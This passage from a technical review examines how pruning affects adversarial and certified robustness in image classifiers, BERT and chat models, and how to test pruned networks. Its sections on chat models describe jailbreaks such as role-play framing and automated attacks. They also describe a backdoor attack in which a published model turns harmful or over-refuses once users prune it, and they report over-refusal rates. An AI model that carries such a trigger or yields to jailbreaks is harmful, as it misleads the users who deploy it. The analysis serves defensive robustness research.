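Some small networks failed to train. On SVHN, CNN-small at 99% sparsity stayed at 19.6% accuracy with both bound-based methods, whichever way the weights were chosen. A network that always predicts the most common digit has the same accuracy. CNN-large also failed with MixTrain at 99%. At 95%, it failed with magnitude pruning but reached 53.7% with HYDRA, close to the dense network's 56.9%. At 99% sparsity, CNN-small has only about 2,100 weights left, while VGG16 has about 153,000, so the same sparsity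 is much more severe for CNN-small.

The small gains at 90% sparsity may not come from the sparsity itself. In a separate series with CROWN-IBP and CNN-large, certified accuracy was between 45.9% and 46.1% at every sparsity from 10% to 90%, compared with 45.5% for the dense network. Because the gain barely changes with sparsity, the extra training during pruning and fine-tuning is a more likely explanation. At 90% sparsity, certified accuracy is also 46.1% in this series but 47.0% in the table, a difference about as large as the gains.

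### Whether pruning makes a network easier to verify

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* that pruning helps certification directly by leaving fewer unstable neurons. A neuron is unstable if its interval before ReLU includes both negative and positive values. A complete verifier must split each unstable neuron into two cases, on and off, so 20 of them can produce about a million combinations. Until it splits a neuron, the verifier replaces ReLU with straight-line limits, which loosens the bound. Pruning tends to narrow the intervals, so fewer of them cross zero. In their adversarially trained networks, the share of unstable neurons generally fell as sparsity rose.

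They also train networks to have fewer unstable neurons. For a neuron whose interval runs from l to u, they add the penalty

$$-\tanh\left(1 + \frac{l \cdot u}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is higher when the interval crosses zero, because the product l·u is then negative. It is weaker for neurons in important channels, as indicated by the batch normalization scale γ.

Li and colleagues tested a seven-layer convolutional network, the largest that fitted on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They pruned it as in the lottery ticket search, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each of 16 rounds. The verifier had 300 seconds for each of 200 test images. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 2/255, first for networks with adversarial training and then for networks with certified training, which lowers a bound on the worst-case loss.

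| Training and network | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, dense | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 |
| Adversarial, 3% of weights left | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 |
| Adversarial, 35% of channels left | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 |
| Certified, dense | 54.1% | – | 43.0% | 6.7 |
| Certified, magnitude pruning | 61.0% | – | 50.1% | 6.7 |
| Certified, HYDRA | 60.5% | – | 48.3% | 8.8 |
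| Certified, magnitude pruning with penalty | 62.2% | – | 51.2% | 6.1 |

Pruning adversarially trained networks raises certified accuracy by 22 points or more, but this does not show that the pruned networks are more robust. The verifier took 279 seconds per image on the dense network, so it must have timed out on most images. The dense network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 68.6%, and that of the network pruned to 3% of its weights anywhere from 23.5% to 55.4%. Pruning certainly made the network easier to verify, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 20 points and accuracy under attack by 13 points.

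The gains with certified training are more convincing, since verification took only a few seconds and clean accuracy rose too. They are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues verified the subnetworks from every round and reported the best, while the dense network gave only one result. The 7.1-point gain from magnitude pruning equals about 14 of the 200 images, but it is an average over five runs, and most other sparsities also beat the dense network. At 8/255, magnitude pruning gained only 0.5 points and the version with the penalty gained 2.2.

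*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that wider networks improve certified training, so having fewer weights can't fully explain why pruning helps. Tighter interval bounds don't always mean higher certified accuracy either. In one setting of *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had interval bounds far looser than the exact ones. Training for tight bounds strongly restricts the weights, and pruning may help partly by changing how the network trains under that restriction.

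Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The same magnitude-pruned networks scored 43.6%, 47.2% and 50.1% with three verifiers, so a comparison between pruning methods needs to use one verifier throughout.

Li and colleagues also reran HYDRA's CROWN-IBP experiment on SVHN with the released code. Magnitude pruning did better than HYDRA at all three sparsities. At 99% sparsity, its certified accuracy was 47.47%, compared with 44.14% for HYDRA. In the original results, HYDRA was ahead at that sparsity, with 42.8% compared with 38.2%. Magnitude pruning was also two points better at 99% sparsity than at 95% in the rerun, so differences of a few points may be noise. HYDRA's advantage looks less secure with CROWN-IBP than with smoothing, but none of these studies reran the smoothing experiments.

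### A theorem for reinforcement learning

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn by trial and error to earn reward. A policy is a network that chooses an action from the state the agent observes. The attacker may alter each observation by up to ε but cannot alter the real state, which determines what happens next. The value V(s) is the total reward the policy can expect from state s, with later rewards counting less. Under the worst attack, this value falls to Ṽ(s).

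The theorem covers feedforward networks that choose among a fixed set of actions, or that output the average of a Gaussian distribution with fixed spread. It limits the value that an attacker can destroy:

$$\max_s \left\{V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right\} \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde{L}\, \epsilon, \qquad \tilde{L} = \prod_l \min\left\{\|W_l\|_F,\; \sqrt{\|W_l\|_1 \|W_l\|_\infty}\right\}$$

The constant α depends on the largest possible reward and on how steeply later rewards are discounted, and c depends on the type of policy. L̃ limits how much the output can change for a given change in the observation, assuming activations such as ReLU that never amplify changes. It is the product of one number per layer, where ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights and ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these norms, so pruning can't increase the bound.

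The title claims more than this, because lowering an upper bound on the damage does not necessarily reduce the damage. In the earlier example of cancelling weights, where the output weights are 0.5 and −0.4, removing the second lowers L̃ from 0.91 to 0.71 but makes the output five times as sensitive to the input. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and that a sharper one, based on the network's behaviour near each state, may rise under pruning. They also note that further training can enlarge the remaining weights, so the result applies only to pruning a fixed set of weights.

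In the paper's experiments, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful. With the settings used for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss of value unless L̃ is below about 0.034. A policy with such a low L̃ would hardly react to what it observes. The true requirement is even stricter, because the proof measures the attack by its ℓ2 length, while the experiments limit the change to each number separately, which allows longer changes.

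Pruning can also tighten the bound on the damage while lowering the reward. Suppose a dense policy earns 3,000 without an attack and 2,000 under attack, and a pruned one earns 1,200 and 1,000. Pruning has cut the damage from 1,000 to 200 but also halved the reward under attack. Removing every weight would reduce the bound to zero, because the policy would then behave the same way whatever it observes. Another theorem by Pedley and colleagues accounts for this by adding the reward lost to pruning as a separate term. That term grows with the size of the removed weights, which is an argument for magnitude pruning.

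The experiments used three simulated robots, four attacks and five training runs per setting. Policies had two hidden layers of 256 units and were pruned gradually during training. For each method, Pedley and colleagues report the sparsity that gave the best average of clean and attacked reward. The table shows results for magnitude pruning, with the dense policy's reward set to 1.

| Robot | Best sparsity | Reward without attack | Average reward under attack |
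|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

These gains are encouraging, but choosing the best sparsity after seeing the rewards inflates them. Pedley and colleagues describe the best range as 30% to 70%, but half of their twelve combinations of robot and pruning method earn their highest reward above 70%. Averaged over the attacks, the worst training run with magnitude pruning earned 0.53 times the dense policy's reward on Walker2d, and the worst run with another method earned 0.22 times. Only three of the twelve combinations beat the dense policy on this worst-run measure. The paper's claim of up to 25% higher "certified robustness" is also misleading, because the experiments measure reward under particular attacks.

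### Carrying a certificate through pruning

A useful guarantee has to account for how much pruning changes the output, and *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) does this for classifiers. Suppose pruning changes each class score by at most τ on every input within the perturbation budget. The correct class's lead over its nearest rival then changes by at most 2τ, so if the pruned network keeps a lead of more than 2τ on all these inputs, the dense network is also certified.

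The paper uses this to verify a large network by checking a smaller one, but the argument also works in reverse. If a dense network has a certified lead of 0.5 on an image and pruning changes each score by at most 0.1, the pruned network keeps a lead of at least 0.3 and needs no new certificate. Finding τ is difficult because it must hold for every permitted input, not only for the test images. Fine-tuning after pruning can change the scores greatly, so at high sparsity it is probably easier to certify the finished network directly.

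## Pruning and attacks on transformers and language models

Most methods for robust pruning were developed on convolutional image classifiers, where a single number, ε, limits how much the attacker can change the image. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a different structure and are often far larger, so adversarial training takes more compute. With text, the attacker swaps words or writes the whole prompt, so there is no small numerical limit like ε.

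### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Piras and colleagues pruned a small vision transformer for CIFAR-10 as a side experiment in their work on S2AP, a method that perturbs HYDRA's importance scores during the mask search. To their knowledge, this is the first adversarial pruning experiment on a transformer. The network has eight layers and about 14 million weights, and they pruned every linear layer except the final classifier. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

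| Sparsity | HYDRA, robust | S2AP, robust | HYDRA, clean | S2AP, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.45% | 27.85% | 63.93% | 64.53% |
| 40% | 25.27% | 26.32% | 63.89% | 64.08% |
| 50% | 24.71% | 25.86% | 63.02% | 63.87% |

(The description of the experiment gives the highest sparsity as 60%, but the results give it as 50%.)

S2AP adds 1.0 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy, about as much as it adds on convolutional networks. Part of the gain may again come from perturbing the weights during fine-tuning.

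At 50% sparsity, the transformer pruned with HYDRA keeps about 7 million weights but has only 24.71% robust accuracy. In the same study, a ResNet-18 pruned with HYDRA to 99% sparsity had 36.10% with about 110,000 weights. Pruning is probably not the main cause of the transformer's low accuracy, since going from 20% to 50% sparsity lowers it by less than two points. The dense network was probably already weak, because transformers have no built-in preference for local patterns and usually need more images than CIFAR-10 provides. That weakness may also explain why the transformer was tested at such low sparsities, since it would have almost no robustness left at 99%.

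Piras and colleagues did not try HARP, which learns a separate pruning rate for each layer, because they consider it unsuited to transformers without a complete rethink. One likely difficulty is that some of a transformer's matrices only work in pairs. How much one token x attends to another token x′ depends on the product

$$(W_Q x) \cdot (W_K x')$$

which, in this network, sums 64 terms for each attention head. If pruning empties a row of W_Q, the matching row of W_K has no effect, however many weights it keeps. With separate rates, HARP could keep 60 rows of one matrix and 10 of the other, and at most 10 terms would survive. HARP may also have less to gain here. On VGG16, it helped by protecting a first layer with only 1,728 weights. The transformer's first layer has 18,432, and its other layers all have the same shape.

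### Robust tickets in BERT

The first work on robust pruning for text used BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights, which is very small by current standards. The model classified texts, for example by whether a film review is positive. A small gradient step can't change one word into another, so adversarial training for text usually perturbs the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Test attacks change the words themselves, so the network faces a different kind of attack from the one it trained against, unlike an image classifier trained and tested with PGD.

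In 2022, Zheng and colleagues introduced RobusT, which learns a mask over BERT's individual weights to find a robust ticket. It is slow. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, measured its training time at about two and a half times that of ordinary PGD training. Their own method, EarlyRobust, uses structured pruning to remove whole attention heads and feed-forward neurons:

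1. Give each head and neuron a trainable coefficient that multiplies its output.
2. Train the weights and coefficients adversarially, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero.
3. Every twentieth of an epoch, compare the current mask with the previous one, and stop once five comparisons in a row show little change.
4. Remove the heads and neurons with the smallest coefficients, but keep at least one head in each layer.
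5. Reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune them on unaltered text.

The search usually ends after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. The table compares methods under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. IMDB contains film reviews, SST-2 contains single sentences from reviews, and AG News contains news articles. Speed is relative to PGD training.

| Method | Speed, IMDB | Clean, IMDB | Attacked, IMDB | Attacked, SST-2 | Attacked, AG News |
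|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.4x | 92.1% | 11.8% | 17.9% | 28.6% |
| EarlyBERT | 15.6x | 91.9% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 32.8% |
| PGD | 1x | 93.2% | 30.2% | 18.1% | 36.8% |
| FreeLB | 1.2x | 93.2% | 35.0% | 29.4% | 34.8% |
| RobusT | 0.4x | 91.8% | 58.6% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| EarlyRobust | 12.6x | 91.8% | 63.8% | 28.8% | 41.0% |

EarlyRobust leads clearly on IMDB. On SST-2, it is slightly behind FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. On AG News, it leads in this comparison but is 6.4 points behind PGD under TextBugger, an attack that also misspells words. EarlyRobust removes only 19% to 32% of the weights outside the word embeddings, so these results don't cover high sparsity.

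The IMDB result is surprising because the last stage uses no adversarial examples, and in image classifiers, ordinary fine-tuning destroyed much of the robustness that pruning had preserved. EarlyBERT is a useful control because it also finds a mask early and fine-tunes on unaltered text, but its search is not adversarial. At the same size, it has 3.4% accuracy under attack, so the adversarial search seems to account for a gain of 60 points. Yet the mask holds less than five kilobytes of information, because it covers only BERT's 144 heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons. A scratch ticket in ResNet-18 takes up about a megabyte.

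TextFooler may also be failing because the pruned network's output scores are uninformative. It uses those scores to decide which words to replace, so they could mislead it much as masked gradients mislead PGD. Xi and colleagues found similar gains on IMDB under two other attacks, but all three attacks can query the network in much the same way. An independent test with an attack adapted to the pruned network would be more convincing.

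### What changes with chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer anyway, for instance by presenting the request as part of a role-playing game. Researchers measure resistance as the share of a fixed list of prompts that the model refuses, or the share that produces a harmful answer. There is no set of permitted changes to search, so a good score on the listed prompts is little evidence of how the model would handle the worst case.

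Pruning also works differently at this scale. Full adversarial training after each cut would cost too much for most users, so most studies prune the model once and don't retrain it. Wanda, a popular method, scores each weight by

$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where ‖X_j‖₂ is the size of the activations that the weight multiplies on a small sample of text. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights that feed each output. Wanda can therefore keep a small weight that multiplies a large activation and remove a larger weight that multiplies a small one. SparseGPT, another common method, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. Neither method takes any account of refusals.

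### A small gain from light pruning

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, report that light pruning makes some models harder to jailbreak. They used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, and tested them on 225 harmful tasks combined with ten jailbreak templates. At 20% sparsity, Llama-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of task. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. At 30% sparsity, Llama-2 Chat refused less often than before pruning.

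Lost ability doesn't easily explain the gain in safety. An automated judge sorted the answers into refusals, incomplete answers and correct ones, and Hasan and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks, so a model that tried to comply but produced nonsense would look less safe. Llama-2 Chat also kept most of its ability at 20% sparsity. It scored 47.49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 48.32% before pruning, and 18.20% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, down from 19.71%. Counting incomplete answers as jailbreaks may exaggerate the reversal at 30% sparsity, where the GSM8K score fell to 15.47% and more answers may have been incomplete.

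Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning helps the model concentrate on the harmful request instead of the text around it. They measured the share of attention from the request's words that goes to other words in the request, and it also peaked at 20% sparsity. The match is suggestive, but they did not test whether this change in attention causes more refusals.

Their other tests add little evidence. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama-2 Chat refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. They also tried an automated attack with ten requests at each sparsity. It succeeded on four requests with the dense model, none at 30% sparsity and four at 40%. They call the result at 30% statistically significant (p = 0.03). However, Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09 for the same counts, before correcting for the four sparsities tested.

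The pruning that produces this gain also compresses the model very little. Attention layers hold about a third of Llama-2's weights, so removing 20% of those weights shrinks the model by only about 6%. Hasan and colleagues found that pruning every layer, or only the feed-forward layers, gave less resistance than pruning only the attention layers.

### Heavier pruning

Results from heavier pruning are mostly worse. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) is mainly about another danger, but it includes a useful baseline for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the paper's figures for how often jailbreaks succeeded, how often the model refused harmless requests, and its average score on five tests of ability.

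| Pruning | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0.4% | 71.2 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 68.2 |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 70.4 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 69.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 1.1% | 58.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% in a 2:4 pattern | 25.0% | 2.8% | 42.1 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 24.6 |

In a 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which some graphics processors can use to run faster. Pruning to this pattern with SparseGPT more than triples the success rate of jailbreaks. The pruned model can still answer many harmful requests but is less likely to refuse them.

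Magnitude pruning at 50% ranks first on jailbreak figures alone and appears to make the model safer than it was before pruning. However, the pruned model scores zero on both programming and maths, so nobody would deploy it. It also refuses only 1.2% of harmless requests, so it has not simply become more cautious. Most likely, it tries to answer harmful requests but produces text too poor to count as harmful.

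At 20% sparsity, all three methods make Qwen slightly easier to jailbreak, whereas Hasan and colleagues found that pruning improved resistance. The studies differ in the model, the layers pruned, the prompts and what counts as a successful jailbreak. Pruning the whole model at 20% removes about three times as many weights as pruning only Llama-2's attention layers, which alone could explain the difference. No study has varied these choices one at a time.

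Removing whole layers does more damage. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between 12.5% and 25% of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Before pruning, the models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests made without a jailbreak, and afterwards they refused between 29% and 51%. Scores for maths and for calling other programs fell to at most 7% of their original values. The pruned models therefore probably answered some of the unsafe requests with nonsense rather than harmful content, but Dhoka and colleagues did not judge which answers were harmful.

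### Resistance or lost ability

To refuse a harmful request, a model must understand the request, recognise it as harmful and follow its instruction to refuse. Pruning can damage any of these abilities, as well as the ability to give a harmful answer. A pruned model may therefore look safer or less safe, depending on which ability it loses first and how the test scores failed answers.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three models with 13 billion weights each and tested them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, toxicity, fairness and resistance to altered text. The scores depend on how each test treats refusals, which the paper defines as any answer outside the expected set, whether the model declined or misunderstood. A refusal raises the privacy score because it leaks nothing, but lowers the score on altered text because it counts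 as a wrong answer.

On this benchmark, pruning half the weights in a 2:4 pattern lowered scores by more than five points on at least three aspects. Storing the weights in 8 bits, which saves about as much memory, never lowered a score by as much as three points. Pruning improved some scores for Llama-2 Chat, but the gains were not consistent across models. The study conflicts with Hasan and colleagues less than it first appears to, because it tests much heavier pruning and mostly measures things other than jailbreaks.

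Losing ability can also make a model more harmful. When Hong and colleagues quantized Llama-2 Chat to 3 bits with GPTQ, its toxicity score worsened by about 50 points, although its MMLU score fell by only about eight. The system prompt told the model not to include toxic content. The versions stored in more bits answered between 10% and 60% of the prompts, while the 3-bit version answered 80%. The 3-bit version also failed to follow simple formatting instructions elsewhere, so Hong and colleagues attribute the toxicity to a general loss of instruction-following. They tested quantization here, but pruning could plausibly have the same effect.

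Counting refusals of harmless requests helps separate these cases. Dhoka and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their pruned models to recover lost abilities, and the choice of training data changed what the models refused. Before pruning, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and fine-tuning without any safety data, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. A common combined score, the average of the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, is 0.73 for the original model and 0.72 for the pruned one, although the pruned model answers half of all unsafe requests.

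Even a direct count of refusals can be wrong. *UniComp* (2026), a benchmark of compressed language models, describes a model that correctly refused a request but wrote the refusal with letters replaced by other characters. The automated judge could not parse the refusal and marked it as a failure.

### Pruning with refusals in mind

Refusals may depend on relatively few weights. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by Wei and colleagues (2024) in which removing as little as 3% of a model's weights compromised its safety. Hasan and colleagues removed more and saw an improvement, so the choice of weights evidently matters more than the number removed. The 2025 paper proposes keeping the parts of the network involved in refusals when a prompt looks adversarial. It reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than the method it builds on, with the same amount of computation.

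*Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (Li, Wang and Duan, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that read both images and text. The method runs the model with and without a safety prompt, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and measures how much each activation grows when the prompt is present. A weight's score is its size times the square root of the growth in the squared activation. For example, if the squared activation rises from 4 to 9, a weight of 0.1 scores 0.22. If the squared activation falls, every weight on that input scores zero, however large, and pruning removes those weights early.

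The table gives the average share of harmful requests that produced a safe response on three benchmarks. All the pruned models are at 50% sparsity and use the safety prompt.

| Model | Dense, no prompt | Dense, with prompt | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 78.0% | 70.3% | 71.1% | 70.4% | 83.5% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 72.7% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 95.5% | 94.4% | 96.5% |

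Standard pruning makes LLaVA less safe and InstructBLIP apparently safer. The InstructBLIP result looks suspicious because even magnitude pruning, which doesn't take safety into account, improves the score. All three benchmarks contain only harmful requests, and the automated judge labels each response safe or unsafe, so an incoherent response probably counts as safe. The new method's gain on LLaVA is more credible, since the other methods lower safety there, and Li, Wang and Duan report that the new method preserves performance on ordinary visual questions. They would need to count refusals of harmless requests to rule out excessive caution.

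Pruning can also target harmful behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that such pruning lowered harm scores under five further types of attack, including translated requests and fine-tuning on harmless data. Because this pruning aims to change the model's behaviour, the result offers little evidence about pruning to save memory.

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* shows that an attacker can publish a model that behaves normally until a user prunes it with a standard method, after which it answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Safety tests on the published model would not detect this, so anyone who prunes a downloaded model needs to repeat the tests on the pruned version.

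## Testing whether a pruned network is robust

A pruned network's measured robustness depends on the attack, the perturbation budget, the dense network it came from and the luck of a training run. A test should therefore control each of these, and the following order works well:

1. Fix the threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and may change.
2. Record the clean and robust accuracy of the dense network.
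3. Run AutoAttack on the whole test set.
4. If anything blocks the gradients, add an adaptive attack, written for this particular network.
5. Measure robust accuracy at many budgets and draw a curve.
6. Compare the network with one made by magnitude pruning with a different rate for each layer.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from the benchmark by Piras and colleagues. They read more than 50 papers to find their 26 methods, and by their count only nine had originally been tested with AutoAttack. (Their table marks ten, probably because Robust Bird and Flying Bird share a paper.) The rest had been tested mainly with PGD, three of them with fewer than ten steps, although a few are older than AutoAttack.

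They report finding 11 working implementations, but their tables contain ten different methods. All ten can remove individual weights, and four can also remove filters. With two datasets, two architectures and three sparsities, that makes 168 networks. Fourteen of these networks have no result, all on SVHN, where some methods repeatedly failed to train.

### Fix the threat model

Tests on CIFAR-10 usually assume an attacker who knows the pruned weights and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Someone who chooses this limit after seeing the results can pick one that makes the network look more robust.

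A common programming error makes the attack's budget too small. Many networks first divide the pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If the attack applies its limit of 8/255 after this step, each pixel can really change by only about 2/255, and robust accuracy looks far too high. Converting the attacked images back to ordinary pixel values and measuring the largest change reveals the mistake.

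Robust accuracy figures on ImageNet are hard to compare when the threat model is unclear. The later S2AP paper by Piras and colleagues reports 36.82% for a dense ResNet-50 supplied by Zhao and Wressnegger, whose own paper reports 28.79% for a dense ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. The S2AP paper states a budget of 8/255 for every test. This is twice the usual budget on ImageNet and should lower robust accuracy, yet the S2AP figure is higher. The two results must come from different networks, budgets or attacks, but it isn't clear which.

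The network's size also needs to be checked, because networks reported to have the same sparsity may actually differ. Counting the non-zero weights in the saved file takes seconds.

A network may also have to cope with accidental changes to its input. Piras and colleagues tested pruned networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and similar damage. As sparsity rose from 80% to 99%, the accuracy of a VGG16 pruned with HYDRA fell from 68.84% to 59.09%, while with HARP it fell only from 70.07% to 66.89%. AutoAttack does not measure accuracy on damaged images, so a network meant for a device with a poor camera needs a separate test.

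### Record the dense network's scores

Without the dense network's scores, we can't tell whether a pruned network does well because of the pruning method or because the dense network was already good. Piras and colleagues mostly used each method's own training code, so the benchmark's post-training pruning methods started from different dense networks. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

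| Method | Dense | 99% sparsity | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.50% | 3.98 | 92% |
| ADMM | 44.42% | 37.21% | 7.21 | 84% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 38.80% | 8.12 | 83% |
| MAD | 43.50% | 29.26% | 14.24 | 67% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 28.95% | 20.53 | 59% |

HARP does best on both measures, the pruned network's robust accuracy and the share of the dense network's robust accuracy that it keeps. HYDRA's pruned network is more robust than ADMM's, but its dense network was also more robust, and ADMM kept a slightly larger share. On VGG16, HYDRA beats ADMM on both measures, keeping 83% of the dense network's robust accuracy while ADMM keeps 75%.

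The share of accuracy that a pruned network keeps can also mislead. A network that guesses among ten classes has 10% accuracy, which is 23% of what ADMM's dense network had. A badly trained dense network also has less accuracy to lose, so pruning it can look harmless. For a network about to go onto a device, its absolute accuracy matters more.

The best way to compare pruning methods is to apply them all to the same dense network. Zhao and Wressnegger did this with a ResNet-18 that had 45.30% robust accuracy before pruning. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA kept 90% of that accuracy and ADMM kept 83%. This comparison is better evidence for HYDRA than its lead in the benchmark.

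Flying Bird and TwinRep never produce a finished dense network, so they provide no dense score to divide the pruned network's score by. A dense network trained separately with the same loss, data and number of epochs is a reasonable substitute.

Clean accuracy should also be reported, because it can rise while robustness falls. On SVHN, HARP's dense ResNet-18 had 90.70% clean and 42.08% robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, it had 93.38% clean and 34.42% robust accuracy.

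### Run AutoAttack on the whole test set

The table gives the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for removing individual weights. The first six columns of figures show accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the last two show clean accuracy at 99% sparsity.

| Method | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 95% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG16, 90% | VGG16, 95% | VGG16, 99% | ResNet-18, clean | VGG16, clean |
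|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 | 42.83 | 41.21 | 42.02 | 83.11 | 79.42 |
| Flying Bird | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 | 43.95 | 44.47 | 40.49 | 75.40 | 72.49 |
| HYDRA | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 | 43.81 | 42.61 | 35.56 | 72.21 | 70.59 |
| ADMM | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 | 39.92 | 38.44 | 31.30 | 71.17 | 57.69 |
| Robust Bird | 43.35 | 44.60 | 37.08 | 41.62 | 41.80 | 37.46 | 69.36 | 67.94 |
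| TwinRep | 42.93 | 41.47 | 36.10 | 41.84 | 40.81 | 38.49 | 64.97 | 69.95 |
| Li and colleagues' tickets | 41.31 | 39.29 | 31.37 | 39.26 | 38.27 | 31.24 | 59.42 | 58.49 |
| MAD | 41.10 | 38.96 | 29.26 | 39.80 | 38.10 | 25.90 | 58.90 | 43.35 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 | 30.49 | 26.39 | 15.43 | 76.33 | 58.36 |
| Scratch tickets | 14.31 | 16.76 | 15.16 | 26.99 | 23.94 | 14.80 | 48.90 | 64.16 |

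Only HARP and Flying Bird stay above 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. Piras and colleagues suggest that both benefit from adjusting how many weights each layer keeps. PwoA's results depend heavily on the architecture. At 90% sparsity, it loses 4 points of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and nearly 15 on VGG16.

Many of these figures are well below those originally published for each method. For ResNet-18, the table compares the published accuracy under PGD with the benchmark's accuracy under AutoAttack.

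| Method and sparsity | Published, PGD | Re-run, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep, 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| TwinRep, 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |
| Robust Bird, 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| Robust Bird, 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 |
| Flying Bird, 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| Flying Bird, 95% | 49.62% | 46.10% | 3.52 |

Piras and colleagues describe these differences as overestimated robustness. That is probably right for most of the gap, but they also retrained the networks in addition to using a stronger attack.

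In the original experiments, testing the same networks with AutoAttack instead of PGD lowered accuracy by about four points for both Flying Bird and HYDRA. A similar drop here would account for nearly all of Flying Bird's difference and about two thirds of TwinRep's.

Retraining probably explains much of the rest. Robust Bird's difference is almost twice as large at 90% sparsity as at 95%, and it's hard to see why AutoAttack would be so much more effective on the denser network. The retrained TwinRep is also more robust with 90% of its weights removed as whole filters (44.30%) than as individual weights (42.93%). The other three methods that can do both are more robust when they remove individual weights, so TwinRep's run with individual weights may have gone badly.

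Running PGD and AutoAttack on the same saved network separates the two effects. A gap of about four points is normal for the networks here. A much larger gap, like the 21 points for HARP on SVHN after training with TRADES, suggests that the network makes PGD's gradients unreliable.

A small test sample can also hide real differences between methods or produce false ones. If a network's true robust accuracy is 45%, the accuracy measured on 10,000 random images will be within about one point of it 95% of the time. On 1,000 images the margin is about three points, and on 200 images about seven. Most gaps between the better methods in the benchmark are smaller than that. Comparing two networks on the same images narrows the margin somewhat, because both tend to fail on the same difficult images.

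### Add an adaptive attack if anything blocks the gradients

AutoAttack assumes that a network gives the same scores for the same image every time and that its gradients point in useful directions. Most pruned networks meet both conditions, because setting weights to zero leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. When a pruned network doesn't meet them, the cause is usually something developers added alongside pruning.

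Rounding the activations is one example, since it blocks the gradient with respect to the image, which storing the weights in 8 bits does not do. Suppose a layer rounds each activation to the nearest 0.1. An activation of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and a very small change leaves it at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the activation by 0.03 changes the rounded value to 0.5, so there may still be adversarial examples close to the original image. An adaptive attack computes its gradients as if there were no rounding, then tests the altered images on the real network. HYDRA passes gradients through its mask in the same way.

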